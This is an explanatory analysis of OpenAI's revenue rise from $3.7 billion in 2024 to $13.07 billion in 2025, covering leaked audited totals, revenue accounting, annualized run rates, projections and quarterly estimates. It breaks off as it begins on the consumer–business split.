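# Sources of OpenAI's revenue growth from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025

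## What OpenAI sells and how its revenue is counted

OpenAI is a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence models that generate text, images and computer code. It sells access to them, mainly through its chatbot, ChatGPT. Its revenue rose by $9.37 billion, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. Consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT probably accounted for more than half of the increase. Revenue from businesses grew faster in percentage terms, but from a smaller base.

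The two totals come from audited financial documents that leaked in June 2026. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the finances of AI companies, published them, and the Financial Times verified the documents. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives the fullest list of figures. Other outlets repeated the totals, including Fortune, whose article *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) credits both Zitron and the Financial Times. The split between consumers and businesses comes from other evidence, mostly statements by OpenAI's managers, and is much less certain than the totals.

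### The products

Anyone can use a basic version of ChatGPT for free, and individuals can pay for higher limits and stronger models. Plus is the standard paid plan, and Pro is a more expensive one for heavy users. Go is a cheap plan that OpenAI launched first in India and expanded worldwide in January 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. Almost all of OpenAI's consumer revenue (income from individuals) in 2025 came from paid plans like these.

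OpenAI sells ChatGPT to organizations through Business, Enterprise and Education plans, which cover their staff or students. The basic price is per seat, or one user's place in the subscription, so a company with 50 seats pays for all 50 even if ten users never log in. By 2026, Business customers could also buy credits for work beyond what their seats included, and OpenAI's guidance on invoices describes Enterprise agreements that charge by use.

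Developers use the API (application programming interface) to run OpenAI's models inside their own software, for example to answer customers' questions on a shop's website. They pay only for what they use, measured in tokens, the units of text that the models process. According to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, a token is about three quarters of an English word. Input (text sent to the model) and output (text the model writes) have separate prices. If input cost $1 per million tokens and output $5, which are invented prices, a law firm that sent in 10 million tokens of contracts and got back 1 million tokens of summaries would pay $15.

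OpenAI earns licensing income from Microsoft, one of its investors. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products and offers the models to customers of Azure, its cloud computing service. Under their partnership, each company also owes the other a percentage of certain sales, known as the revenue share.

These products do not divide neatly into "consumer" and "business". OpenAI's managers tend to speak of "enterprise" revenue, but Enterprise is also the name of one plan, so "business revenue" is clearer. Under either name, a figure may or may not include the API, so each one has to be checked. Journalists sometimes divide revenue differently. Palazzolo's *A Peek Behind OpenAI’s Financials; Don’t Underestimate China* compared ChatGPT subscriptions with the API and reported that subscriptions brought in well over half of revenue. That share includes workplace subscriptions, which count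 as business revenue in a split between consumers and businesses, so a large share for subscriptions does not necessarily mean a large share for consumers.

None of the rise came from advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, and only for logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or Go (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Other countries followed later that year. Three weeks before the test started, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already described a free tier supported by ads and commerce as part of the business "today" in her January 18 essay, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). She also presented commerce (help with shopping inside ChatGPT) as a recent addition and gave no amount for it.

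### When a sale becomes revenue

Under accounting rules, revenue is what a company earns in a period by delivering what it sold, regardless of when customers pay. OpenAI has not published accounts for the whole group, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, reports that OpenAI complies with GAAP, the generally accepted accounting principles of the United States. Microsoft follows the same principles, and its annual report for the year to June 2026 explains how it applies them to subscriptions and metered services. It records subscription revenue evenly over the contract and metered revenue as customers use the service. It records money received in advance as unearned revenue, a liability, until it delivers the service.

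If a customer pays $240 on October 1 for a one-year subscription, the company receives the cash that day but earns the revenue over the year, at $20 a month. By December 31 it has earned $60, which counts toward that year's revenue. The other $180 counts toward the following year's.

Prepaid contracts with organizations work the same way. If a university pays $30,000 on July 1 for 100 seats for twelve months, OpenAI counts half of the money as revenue in that calendar year and half in the next. An announcement of the deal would probably mention the full value, so adding up such announcements would overstate the year's revenue.

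OpenAI can receive cash for API use before or after it records the revenue. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, customers with new API accounts buy credits in advance and draw them down with use, and unused credits expire after a year without a refund. If a developer buys $100 of credits in December and uses $10 of them by the end of the month, OpenAI has received $100 in cash and earned $10 in revenue. Credits the developer never uses become revenue no later than when they expire. Some customers are instead billed at the end of the month, and their December use is December revenue even though they pay in January.

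The delay between payment and revenue hardly matters for monthly plans, because it is never more than a month. It matters more for annual plans at a growing company. Each autumn the company sells more annual plans than it did the autumn before, so it defers more revenue into the next year than it carries over from the last one. Adding up customers' payments therefore somewhat overestimates the year's revenue.

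### Annualized revenue

Much of the public discussion of OpenAI's income is about annualized revenue, which is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. People also call it the run rate or, loosely, ARR, which properly stands for annual recurring revenue. It reflects the pace of sales in that month rather than the revenue earned over a year.

If a company isn't growing, its annual revenue and annualized revenue are the same. A company that takes in $65 million every month has revenue of $780 million for the year, and its annualized revenue in December is also $780 million. A company that takes in $10 million in January and adds $10 million each month, reaching $120 million in December, also has revenue of $780 million for the year. But its annualized revenue in December is $1.44 billion, because the calculation multiplies that month's revenue by twelve.

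The size of the gap depends only on the path of growth. If monthly revenue grows at a steady rate and December's figure is *k* times that of the previous December, then

annualized December revenue ÷ revenue for the year = 12 × (1 − *k*^(−1/12)) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*).

If monthly revenue doubles over the twelve months, the ratio of annualized to actual revenue is about 1.35. If it triples, the ratio is about 1.57. Real companies grow in jumps, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows that a large gap need not mean that anyone has manipulated the accounts. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese-language article by 董 that relays Bloomberg's reporting, puts the actual 2025 revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, at about $4.6 billion, at a time when the company's announced annualized revenue had passed $9 billion. Steady growth of about sixfold over the year would produce that ratio.

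Companies also calculate the measure in different ways. 董 explains that some extrapolate from a quarter instead of a month, and some add up the value of contracts for the next twelve months. Sacra notes that OpenAI's annualized figures leave out licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals, so dividing one of them by twelve will not quite give a month's revenue in the accounting sense. Friar introduces a series of yearly figures as "revenue" and then labels them "ARR" in the same sentence. Subtracting one of those figures from the next gives the change in pace between two points in time, which can be much larger than the change in revenue between two years.

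### Gross and net reporting

Software companies often sell through resellers, such as cloud providers that list the software next to their own products. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a reseller, and the reseller keeps $30. Under gross reporting, the software company records $100 of revenue and a $30 expense. Under net reporting, it records $70 of revenue and no expense. The profit is the same either way. If the reseller kept $80 instead, gross revenue would still be $100, but net revenue would be only $20.

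A company's role in a sale determines how much revenue it reports under the American revenue standard, ASC 606. RevenueHub (2020), a reference site on the standard, explains that a principal, which provides the product itself, reports the gross amount, while an agent, which arranges the sale for someone else, reports only its fee or commission. Deciding which role a company plays still requires some judgment. Mills reports that Anthropic records the full $100 when a customer spends $100 on its service through a cloud provider, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that the difference depends on how each company sees its role, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. According to 董, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, considers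 both methods acceptable in principle as long as a company uses one consistently.

When a business uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI books the sale net, only part of that business's spending counts as OpenAI's revenue. Business use of the models could therefore have grown by more than the revenue figures suggest. A switch from net to gross reporting between one year and the next would make revenue appear to grow without any new sales, but Zitron mentions no such switch between 2024 and 2025.

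### Five kinds of evidence

The evidence on the $9.37 billion increase in revenue comes from audited accounts, interim disclosures to shareholders, management statements, customer counts combined with prices, and payments between OpenAI and its partners.

Audited accounts are the best evidence for a total. An auditor's "reasonable assurance" is a high standard, though it doesn't guarantee that the audit will catch every material misstatement, as Deloitte's report in OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 notes. Accounts can also contain a breakdown by product, as Microsoft's do. When accounts are leaked, outsiders see only the lines that a journalist prints, and Zitron printed no such breakdown. The public accounts of OpenAI's subsidiaries don't supply the missing breakdown. OpenAI Ireland, for instance, acts as an agent in its contracts with customers and reports them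 net, while its parent pays it its costs plus a margin, so its revenue would be a poor measure of how much European customers spend.

Interim disclosures are figures that a company gives its shareholders for part of a year. *OpenAI's First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, draws on such disclosures for the first six months of 2025. Subtracting the first-half revenue from the audited annual total gives the second-half revenue, which helps show when the growth occurred. Interim figures are usually unaudited, and a half-year total on its own can't be used to determine who paid.

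Only people inside OpenAI can see the split, so management's statements are the only direct evidence of it, but managers choose what to disclose and when. A percentage given in an interview may refer to annualized revenue or to revenue for a year, and it may or may not count the API as business revenue. A change in definition between two dates can therefore look like a trend.

Multiplying the number of paying customers by the price and the months they paid gives a check on revenue that does not depend on management's percentages, although the counts often come from the company. Most mistakes come from using the year-end count instead of the average. If a service grows evenly from 1 million to 2 million subscribers over a year at $10 a month, the average is 1.5 million and revenue is about $180 million, but the year-end count would give $240 million. Discounts and local prices lower the true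 figure further. If an app store takes a commission on subscriptions, the figure also depends on whether the company reports revenue gross or net of that commission.

Figures for partners' payments can be exact to the million. Companies must disclose dealings with a related party, meaning an investor or partner close enough that readers of the accounts should know about the relationship, so Microsoft, which holds roughly a quarter of OpenAI, reports its dealings with the company. But the revenue Microsoft discloses is money it receives from OpenAI, which is mostly a cost to OpenAI rather than a sale. Microsoft's financial year also runs from July to June, so no single report matches OpenAI's calendar year. The leaked documents also show what SoftBank and Microsoft each paid OpenAI in 2025. Those payments are the only part of OpenAI's revenue that Zitron's report links to named customers.

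## What the leaked audited statements show about revenue

Zitron published the figures on June 15, 2026, and had also shared them with the Financial Times. People familiar with the matter confirmed them to the newspaper, according to its article *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*. OpenAI declined to comment.

The Financial Times article gives 2025 revenue only as "about $13bn" and doesn't mention revenue for 2024. The figures of $13.07 billion for 2025 and $3.7 billion for 2024 therefore come from Zitron's reading of the documents. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a blog post from the same week, lists five other outlets, including Reuters and The Next Web, that republished the numbers and credited only the Financial Times.

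Zitron had no obvious reason to exaggerate OpenAI's revenue, because he had spent months arguing that it was much lower than reported. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* recounts that in April 2026 he called the widely reported total of $13 billion "very unlikely". He put revenue for the first half of 2025 at $2.27 billion, based on leaked figures from Microsoft's Azure, while OpenAI had told its shareholders it was $4.3 billion. The documents he obtained two months later supported the $13 billion total.

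### Revenue and the costs beside it

Revenue rose by $9.37 billion, or 253%, from 2024 to 2025. Zitron rounds the 2024 figure to the nearest $100 million, but his other figures allow a more precise estimate. Subtracting the 2024 operating loss ($8.78 billion) from total costs ($12.48 billion) gives revenue of $3.70 billion, accurate to about $10 million. The same calculation for 2025 gives $13.07 billion, allowing for rounding.

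| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion | $9.37 billion | 3.5 |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion | $4.85 billion | 2.8 |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | $4.62 billion | 5.2 |

OpenAI's revenue grew faster than its cost of revenue, which is the direct cost of delivering what it sells, such as the computing needed to answer paying customers' questions. *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* calculates from these figures that OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting that cost, rose from 28% to 43%. Cheaper computing, higher prices, or a shift toward products that cost less to run could explain the improvement. Separate margins for subscriptions and the API might help us infer from the overall change which of them grew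 faster, but Zitron's figures don't include them.

OpenAI's spending on sales and marketing grew faster than its revenue. The company brought in $3.33 of revenue for each dollar it spent on sales and marketing in 2024, and $2.28 in 2025. If revenue had kept pace with this spending, it would have reached about $19 billion in 2025.

The extra spending probably brought in some of the new customers, but the totals don't show how many. Growth also raises sales costs, because a company that signs more contracts pays more commission to its sales staff. Some customers would have signed up without any marketing, and some spending late in 2025 may have won customers who brought in little revenue until 2026. Separating these effects would require something like comparing places where OpenAI advertised with similar places where it did not.

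The spending also doesn't show which customers OpenAI was pursuing, because Zitron doesn't separate consumer advertising from the cost of staff who sell to businesses. Some of it may not have been ordinary marketing. OpenAI paid $527 million of the 2025 amount to Microsoft, which supplies it with computing. That money might have paid for running ChatGPT for free users, but Zitron doesn't explain the charge.

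The net loss attributable to OpenAI rose from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion, mostly because of a non-cash charge unrelated to sales, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times.

### The missing breakdown

Zitron gives one revenue total for each year and doesn't break it down by product, type of customer, country, quarter or month. The only smaller amounts he gives are the payments from SoftBank ($867 million) and Microsoft ($303 million). The Financial Times adds a figure for monthly revenue at the end of 2025 but doesn't say whether it came from the audited documents.

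The documents may contain more than Zitron has published. He called them detailed, said he needed time to work through them, and promised a follow-up within a month. A version of his post modified on August 26 has the same figures and no breakdown, and he doesn't seem to have published a breakdown elsewhere by early December 2026.

The documents may also lack a useful breakdown of revenue. American accounting rules require listed companies to divide their revenue into meaningful categories, but let private companies, as OpenAI was in 2025, leave out most of that detail. OpenAI might still have followed the stricter rules if it prepared the statements with a stock market listing in mind.

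A stock market listing would probably settle the matter, because OpenAI would have to publish a filing with audited accounts before it could sell shares. In June 2026 the company confidentially filed papers for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, can review a confidential draft before investors see it.

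OpenAI does not appear to have published its IPO filing yet. Anthropic's was public by late October, when Forlini (2026) was still predicting how OpenAI's finances would compare in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*. On December 6, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) described the offering as still ahead. Even newer revenue totals have come from unnamed people. For example, The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relied on a person familiar with what OpenAI had told investors.

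### How far to trust the totals

Auditors typically check revenue by comparing a sample of recorded sales with contracts, invoices and payments, and by checking that the company recorded sales from late December in the right year. They look for errors large enough to matter to a reader of the accounts, and often set that threshold at around 0.5% to 1% of revenue, which for OpenAI in 2025 would be roughly $65 million to $130 million. Nobody has reported the threshold OpenAI's auditor used, but an error of that size would barely change the $9.37 billion increase from 2024.

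An audit normally doesn't cover figures outside the accounts that a company uses to describe its growth, such as annualized revenue, weekly user counts or a percentage that an executive gives in an interview. It also doesn't show why customers bought more. If the notes to the accounts did contain a split of revenue by product, the auditor would have examined it, so it would be much stronger evidence than the same percentage in a speech.

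The auditor checked OpenAI's statements, not a journalist's summary of them. Neither Zitron's post nor the Financial Times article names the auditor or quotes its opinion. Both also leave out the notes to the statements, which would explain how OpenAI recorded sales through partners and whether it reclassified any 2024 figures to make the two years comparable. Garfinkle reserved judgment on figures she had not seen herself and expected an IPO filing to supply the final versions.

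*OpenAI's financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (Edwards, 2026) reproduces the main figures accurately but incorrectly says that OpenAI spent $2.37 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and $1.60 in 2025. Those are its operating losses per dollar of revenue, and its spending per dollar was $3.37 in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025.

Reports of unaudited figures can be much further off. In October 2026 Mills put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion, about $20 billion below what other outlets had reported, a difference larger than OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

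The annual totals are better supported, since people had reported nearly the same numbers before the leak. A person familiar with OpenAI's finances gave the $3.7 billion figure for 2024 in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Expects Revenue Will Triple to $12.7 Billion This Year* (2025). Disclosures to shareholders that Palazzolo and colleagues obtained put revenue for the first half of 2025 at around $4.3 billion, about 16% more than in all of 2024, which also implies about $3.7 billion for 2024.

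Two reports from early 2026 also support the leaked total for 2025. CGTN's *OpenAI sees $600 billion in compute spending through 2030* (2026) says a source told Reuters that revenue was $13 billion. The Decoder, citing The Information, gave $13.1 billion. Both figures are consistent with rounding $13.07 billion. These reports probably all trace back to OpenAI, so they are not independent measurements of its sales. But they make it unlikely that Zitron miscopied a total, and they show that the 2025 figure circulating before the leak was not inflated.

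### Targets for 2025

Some reports say that OpenAI beat its 2025 revenue target by about $3 billion, and others say that it beat its forecast by $100 million, because they compare its revenue with different targets.

OpenAI's earliest dated projection for 2025 revenue, from 2024, was $11.6 billion. It appeared in an investor presentation that The Information viewed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets ambitious revenue target of $25 billion in two years*, and the New York Times reported the same number in September 2024. By March 26, 2025, the projection had risen to $12.7 billion, Bloomberg Law reported. Around the middle of the year, when OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $10 billion, internal forecasts seen by The Information put 2025 revenue at $13 billion, according to The Decoder. This is probably the forecast that OpenAI later beat by $100 million, since its revenue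 was $13.1 billion.

| Date of projection | Projected revenue for 2025 | Amount by which revenue exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 or earlier | $11.6 billion | $1.47 billion (13%) |
| March 2025 or earlier | $12.7 billion | $0.37 billion (3%) |
| Around mid-2025 | $13 billion | $0.07 billion (0.5%) |
| Unknown | $10 billion | $3.07 billion (31%) |

The $10 billion revenue target appeared in the Reuters report that CGTN carried in February 2026, four months before the leak, and the source did not say when OpenAI had set it. Neither Zitron nor the Financial Times mentions any revenue target. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, repeated the target in June next to the leaked figures, which could give the impression that it came from the audited documents.

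OpenAI may have set the $10 billion target before September 2024, or used it as a cautious budget alongside the higher forecasts it showed investors. The target may also have covered only part of revenue. The same Reuters source said that OpenAI had spent $8 billion in 2025, against a target of $9 billion, although the audited costs were $34 billion. The source must have meant something narrower than total spending, perhaps cash burn, and may have described the revenue target just as loosely. Without a date or definition for that target, the fact that revenue exceeded it by 31% is not good evidence that sales surprised OpenAI's managers during 2025.

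OpenAI's earlier projections suggest that it expected most of the growth. Its 2024 projection of $11.6 billion implied an increase of $7.9 billion, or 84% of the actual increase. Its March 2025 projection implied an increase of $9.0 billion, or 96%, and Bloomberg Law attributed that expectation to the strength of OpenAI's paid software. The mix of sales could still have differed from the plan, with one product making up for another's shortfall. But there is little room for unplanned sales later in the year to have added billions to the total, unless planned sales fell short by a similar amount.

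## Monthly revenue during 2025 and at the end of the year

Many articles about the leak say that OpenAI was taking in nearly $2 billion a month by the end of 2025. RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount* and TechSpot both give this figure alongside the totals from the audited documents. But Zitron published no monthly revenue figures, and annual accounts don't usually include them.

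The claim probably spread from the Financial Times, whose article on the leak says OpenAI was generating $2 billion a month by the end of 2025, up from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024. The newspaper gives no source for this comparison.

OpenAI had published nearly the same comparison eleven weeks before the leak. In a funding announcement dated March 31, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was generating $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024 and "now" $2 billion a month. "Now" meant March 2026, three months later than the date in the Financial Times. Nobody has established whether the newspaper took the numbers from this announcement and misdated the second one, had a separate source for December, or saw a monthly figure in a part of the documents that Zitron didn't publish.

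The newspaper's figure could also be correct as a round number. Other evidence puts December's revenue at about $1.8 billion, which rounds to $2 billion.

### The dated figures

Palazzolo and colleagues give the best figure for part of 2025, $4.3 billion in revenue from January to June. Most of the other partial-year figures are annualized.

OpenAI said its annualized revenue had reached $10 billion as of June, up from about $5.5 billion in December 2024 (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion*, 2025). On July 30, The Information reported that it had reached $12 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Doubles Yearly Revenue to $12 Billion*, 2025), citing a person who had spoken to OpenAI executives (Muppidi, 2025). Three weeks later, Friar confirmed that pace, telling CNBC that July was OpenAI's first month with $1 billion in revenue (Crouse, *OpenAI Can’t Get Enough Compute*,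 2025).

In her January essay, Friar gave annualized revenue of "$20B+" for 2025, without naming a month. The Information, citing a person familiar with the figure, reported annualized revenue of $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $25 billion by the end of February 2026, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*. Revenue for the whole first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion, according to Dey (2026), in *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*, which draws on documents that OpenAI had shared with its shareholders.

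| Period or date | Reported figure | Per month | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion a quarter | $0.33 billion | Company statement | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | $5.5 billion | $0.46 billion | Annualized | Daily Sabah |
| 2024, month not given | $6 billion | $0.50 billion | Annualized | Friar |
| January to June 2025 | $4.3 billion | $0.72 billion | Revenue, from shareholder disclosures | Palazzolo and colleagues |
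| June 2025 | $10 billion | $0.83 billion | Annualized | Daily Sabah |
| July 2025 | $12 billion | $1.00 billion | Annualized | PYMNTS |
| 2025, month not given | "$20B+" | $1.67 billion or more | Annualized | Friar |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | $1.78 billion | Annualized | RTÉ |
| End of 2025 | $2 billion a month | $2.00 billion | Newspaper's statement, no source given | Financial Times |
| End of February 2026 | More than $25 billion | More than $2.08 billion | Annualized | RTÉ |
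| January to March 2026 | $5.7 billion | $1.90 billion | Revenue, from shareholder documents | Dey |
| March 31, 2026 | $2 billion a month | $2.00 billion | Company statement | OpenAI |

Headlines have often confused these kinds of figure. PYMNTS called the $12 billion "yearly revenue", and ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans as AI giant targets 'practical adoption'* says that OpenAI "made $20bn in 2025", about 50% more than it earned. *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* (Rajan, 2025) instead understates the growth. The 16% compares six months of 2025 with all twelve months of 2024, so average monthly revenue had more than doubled.

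### The pace at the end of 2024

The figures for late 2024 are inconsistent. Revenue of $1 billion a quarter is $4 billion annualized, well below both the $5.5 billion that Daily Sabah reported for December and Friar's $6 billion.

The audited 2024 total of $3.7 billion fits the higher figures for annualized revenue at the end of that year better. Friar put annualized revenue at $2 billion for 2023. If monthly revenue had grown from that level at a steady percentage rate, OpenAI would have earned about $3.0 billion in 2024 if it ended the year at $4 billion annualized, about $3.6 billion if it ended at $5.5 billion, and about $3.8 billion if it ended at $6 billion. Growth wasn't that steady, but the lowest figure would be consistent with the audited total only if the growth came very early in 2024.

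Revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was about $1.3 billion on the path that ends at $5.5 billion. OpenAI may have rounded that down to $1 billion or been describing a milestone it had already passed by the end of the year.

OpenAI's apparent growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. The Financial Times presents an increase from $1 billion a quarter to $2 billion a month, which is sixfold, as a single year's growth. Annualized revenue rose only about 3.9-fold, from $5.5 billion in December 2024 to $21.4 billion at the end of 2025.

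### The two halves of 2025

The reported 16% rise matches the audited total for 2024, so OpenAI probably did not revise its 2024 revenue by more than about $0.1 billion between the shareholder disclosures and the leaked statements.

OpenAI's revenue was $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, which leaves $8.77 billion of the $13.07 billion total for July to December. Monthly revenue therefore averaged $1.46 billion in the second half, about twice the first-half average of $0.72 billion. Zitron's earlier estimate of $2.27 billion for the first half would have required an average of $1.8 billion a month from July onward, but Friar put July's revenue at $1 billion.

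OpenAI had planned for this acceleration, since the $13 billion target that Rajan reported left $8.7 billion for the second half.

About three quarters of the $9.37 billion increase came in the second half of 2025. Revenue averaged $1.85 billion per half-year in 2024. It exceeded that average by $2.45 billion in the first half of 2025 and by $6.92 billion in the second.

OpenAI entered 2025 with much higher monthly revenue than it had averaged in 2024, which accounts for some of the increase. If revenue had stayed at the December 2024 pace of $5.5 billion a year, the 2025 total would still have been $1.8 billion higher than in 2024, about a fifth of the actual increase. With Friar's figure of $6 billion, the share would be about a quarter. The remaining three quarters or more came from growth during 2025, through new customers, higher spending per customer or both.

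### Paths from July to December

The second-half total of $8.77 billion allows only a rough check of the $2 billion claim. If revenue rose by the same amount each month, the six-month total would be six times the average of the July and December figures. Starting from $1.0 billion in July, revenue would total $8.3 billion if it reached $1.78 billion in December and $9.0 billion if it reached $2.0 billion. Under the same assumption, the actual total implies December revenue of $1.92 billion.

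But growth probably wasn't linear, and a slight curve is enough to make either December figure fit. Both of the invented paths below add up to exactly $8.77 billion.

| Month in 2025 | Growth slows late in the year | Growth continues to the end |
|---|---|---|
| July | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| August | $1.20 billion | $1.15 billion |
| September | $1.40 billion | $1.32 billion |
| October | $1.65 billion | $1.52 billion |
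| November | $1.74 billion | $1.78 billion |
| December | $1.78 billion | $2.00 billion |
| Total | $8.77 billion | $8.77 billion |

The monthly figures on the two paths never differ by more than $0.22 billion, so the audited total is compatible with either December figure and with a marked slowdown before the end of the year. RTTNews writes that growth accelerated throughout 2025, but the published totals don't show that it was still accelerating in the last months.

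### What annualized revenue leaves out

The $1.78 billion for December may be too low, because OpenAI has left Microsoft licensing and large one-time deals out of its annualized revenue. Daily Sabah reported that a spokesperson confirmed this for the $10 billion figure in June 2025. Durán reported in *OpenAI doubles annual revenue to US$10b in six months* that the figure included consumer products, ChatGPT for businesses and the API.

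These exclusions make sense for a measure of pace. If a customer made a one-time $100 million purchase in June, multiplying that month's revenue by twelve would add $1.2 billion to annualized revenue. Audited revenue would include the $100 million only once. So if OpenAI used the same definition at the end of the year, its accounting revenue for December was somewhat higher than $1.78 billion.

The excluded Microsoft revenue is probably too small to matter much. Even if all of Microsoft's $303 million in payments for 2025 was licensing revenue, spread evenly over the year, it would add about $25 million a month and bring December to $1.81 billion. December would need about $220 million of excluded revenue to reach $2.0 billion.

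Large one-time deals are harder to estimate because OpenAI hasn't said what counts as one or how much they brought in. Even if OpenAI also excluded all of SoftBank's $867 million, and that money was spread evenly, December revenue would be only about $1.88 billion. But a large one-time contract fulfilled in December could have raised that month's revenue to $2 billion without affecting the annualized figure.

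Drawing straight lines between the annualized figures for December 2024 and June, July and December 2025 gives revenue of $12.4 billion for 2025 as a whole. As expected, this is below audited revenue, by about $0.7 billion. Excluded sales could explain the whole gap, but so could growth that came earlier in each half of the year than a straight line assumes. The $0.7 billion therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the sales OpenAI left out.

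It's also unclear whether the definition stayed the same. The spokesperson was describing the June figure. Friar doesn't define "$20B+" in her essay, and RTÉ doesn't mention any exclusions from the $21.4 billion.

### Quarterly revenue

Reports from 2026 compare new results with those of a year earlier, so they can be used to estimate revenue in each quarter of 2025. The comparisons use actual rather than annualized revenue, so the exclusions from annualized revenue shouldn't affect them.

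The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* implies that revenue was about $1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025. That leaves about $2.4 billion of first-half revenue for the second quarter, or $0.8 billion a month, which fits well with June's annualized revenue of $10 billion.

The estimate for the third quarter of 2025 is based on a call that OpenAI held with investors on November 10, 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that revenue in July to September 2026 was $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If that means 2.7 to 2.95 times as much, revenue was between $3.4 billion and $3.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which leaves $5.1 billion to $5.4 billion of the second-half total for the fourth quarter.

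| Quarter | Estimated revenue | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $1.9 billion | $0.63 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $2.4 billion | $0.80 billion |
| July to September 2025 | $3.4 billion to $3.7 billion | $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion |
| October to December 2025 | $5.1 billion to $5.4 billion | $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion |
| January to March 2026 (reported) | $5.7 billion | $1.9 billion |

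The fourth-quarter estimate is the least certain because it is calculated by subtracting the estimates for the earlier quarters from the annual total. If third-quarter revenue was actually $3.9 billion, for instance, fourth-quarter revenue was $4.9 billion. Still, the fourth quarter was clearly the largest of the year and probably accounted for about 40% of annual revenue.

Growth then seems to have slowed sharply. Average monthly revenue rose by at least $0.4 billion from the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth, but by only $0.1 or $0.2 billion from the fourth quarter to the first quarter of 2026. This resembles the path on which growth slowed before the end of the year. A large one-time deal in the fourth quarter would produce a similar pattern, because it would raise revenue in that quarter but not the next.

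### Evidence from early 2026

OpenAI's revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 is the best evidence against a December figure of $2.0 billion. If December revenue had been that high, the next three months would have brought in $6.0 billion even without any growth.

Part of that difference could arise because the first quarter of 2026 had 90 days, three fewer than three 31-day months like December, and customers who pay by use may spend less in a shorter month. At a constant daily rate, $2.0 billion in December would correspond to $5.8 billion in the first quarter, still slightly more than the reported $5.7 billion. If December revenue was $1.78 billion, the same calculation gives about $5.2 billion, so the reported figure would mean that sales were still growing.

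A fall in revenue after December would be surprising in a quarter when OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly rose by 17%. But it is possible, particularly if a large deal had lifted December's revenue.

The 17% rise is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement on March 31 that it was generating $2 billion a month. Annualized revenue of $25 billion is $2.08 billion a month. If OpenAI earned that in February and at least $1.78 billion in January, at most about $1.84 billion of the quarter's revenue is left for March.

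The $25 billion might be the pace in the last days of February rather than for the month as a whole, which would explain some of the mismatch but not all of it. If the daily pace rose evenly from $21.4 billion a year at the end of December to $25 billion at the end of February, and then stayed there, revenue for the quarter would have been about $5.9 billion. That is about 3% more than OpenAI reported, even though annualized revenue should be lower than accounting revenue because it leaves out licensing and one-time deals. OpenAI may have changed its definition, or its run rate may count some sales before deductions that reduce revenue in the accounts.

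If the year-end figure was also 3% too high, December's revenue excluding one-time deals and licensing was about $1.73 billion, not $1.78 billion. Adding some of the excluded revenue would raise it to around $1.8 billion. That total is plausible because monthly revenue averaged $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion in the fourth quarter and $1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A range of $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion covers most of the uncertainty. The figure of $2 billion a month better describes March 2026, the date OpenAI gave for it.

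## OpenAI's own account of the split and the causes

Outsiders can only divide the increase between consumers and businesses by using a few rounded percentages that OpenAI and its managers have given since late 2024. Based on these percentages and the audited totals, consumers account for between 54% and 68% of the $9.37 billion increase, and businesses account for the rest.

### The split in 2024

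On October 28, 2024, Friar told Bloomberg TV that roughly 75% of OpenAI's business came from consumer subscriptions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says 75% of Its Revenue Comes From Paying Consumers* (2024). She didn't say whether the figure covered the year so far or the latest month.

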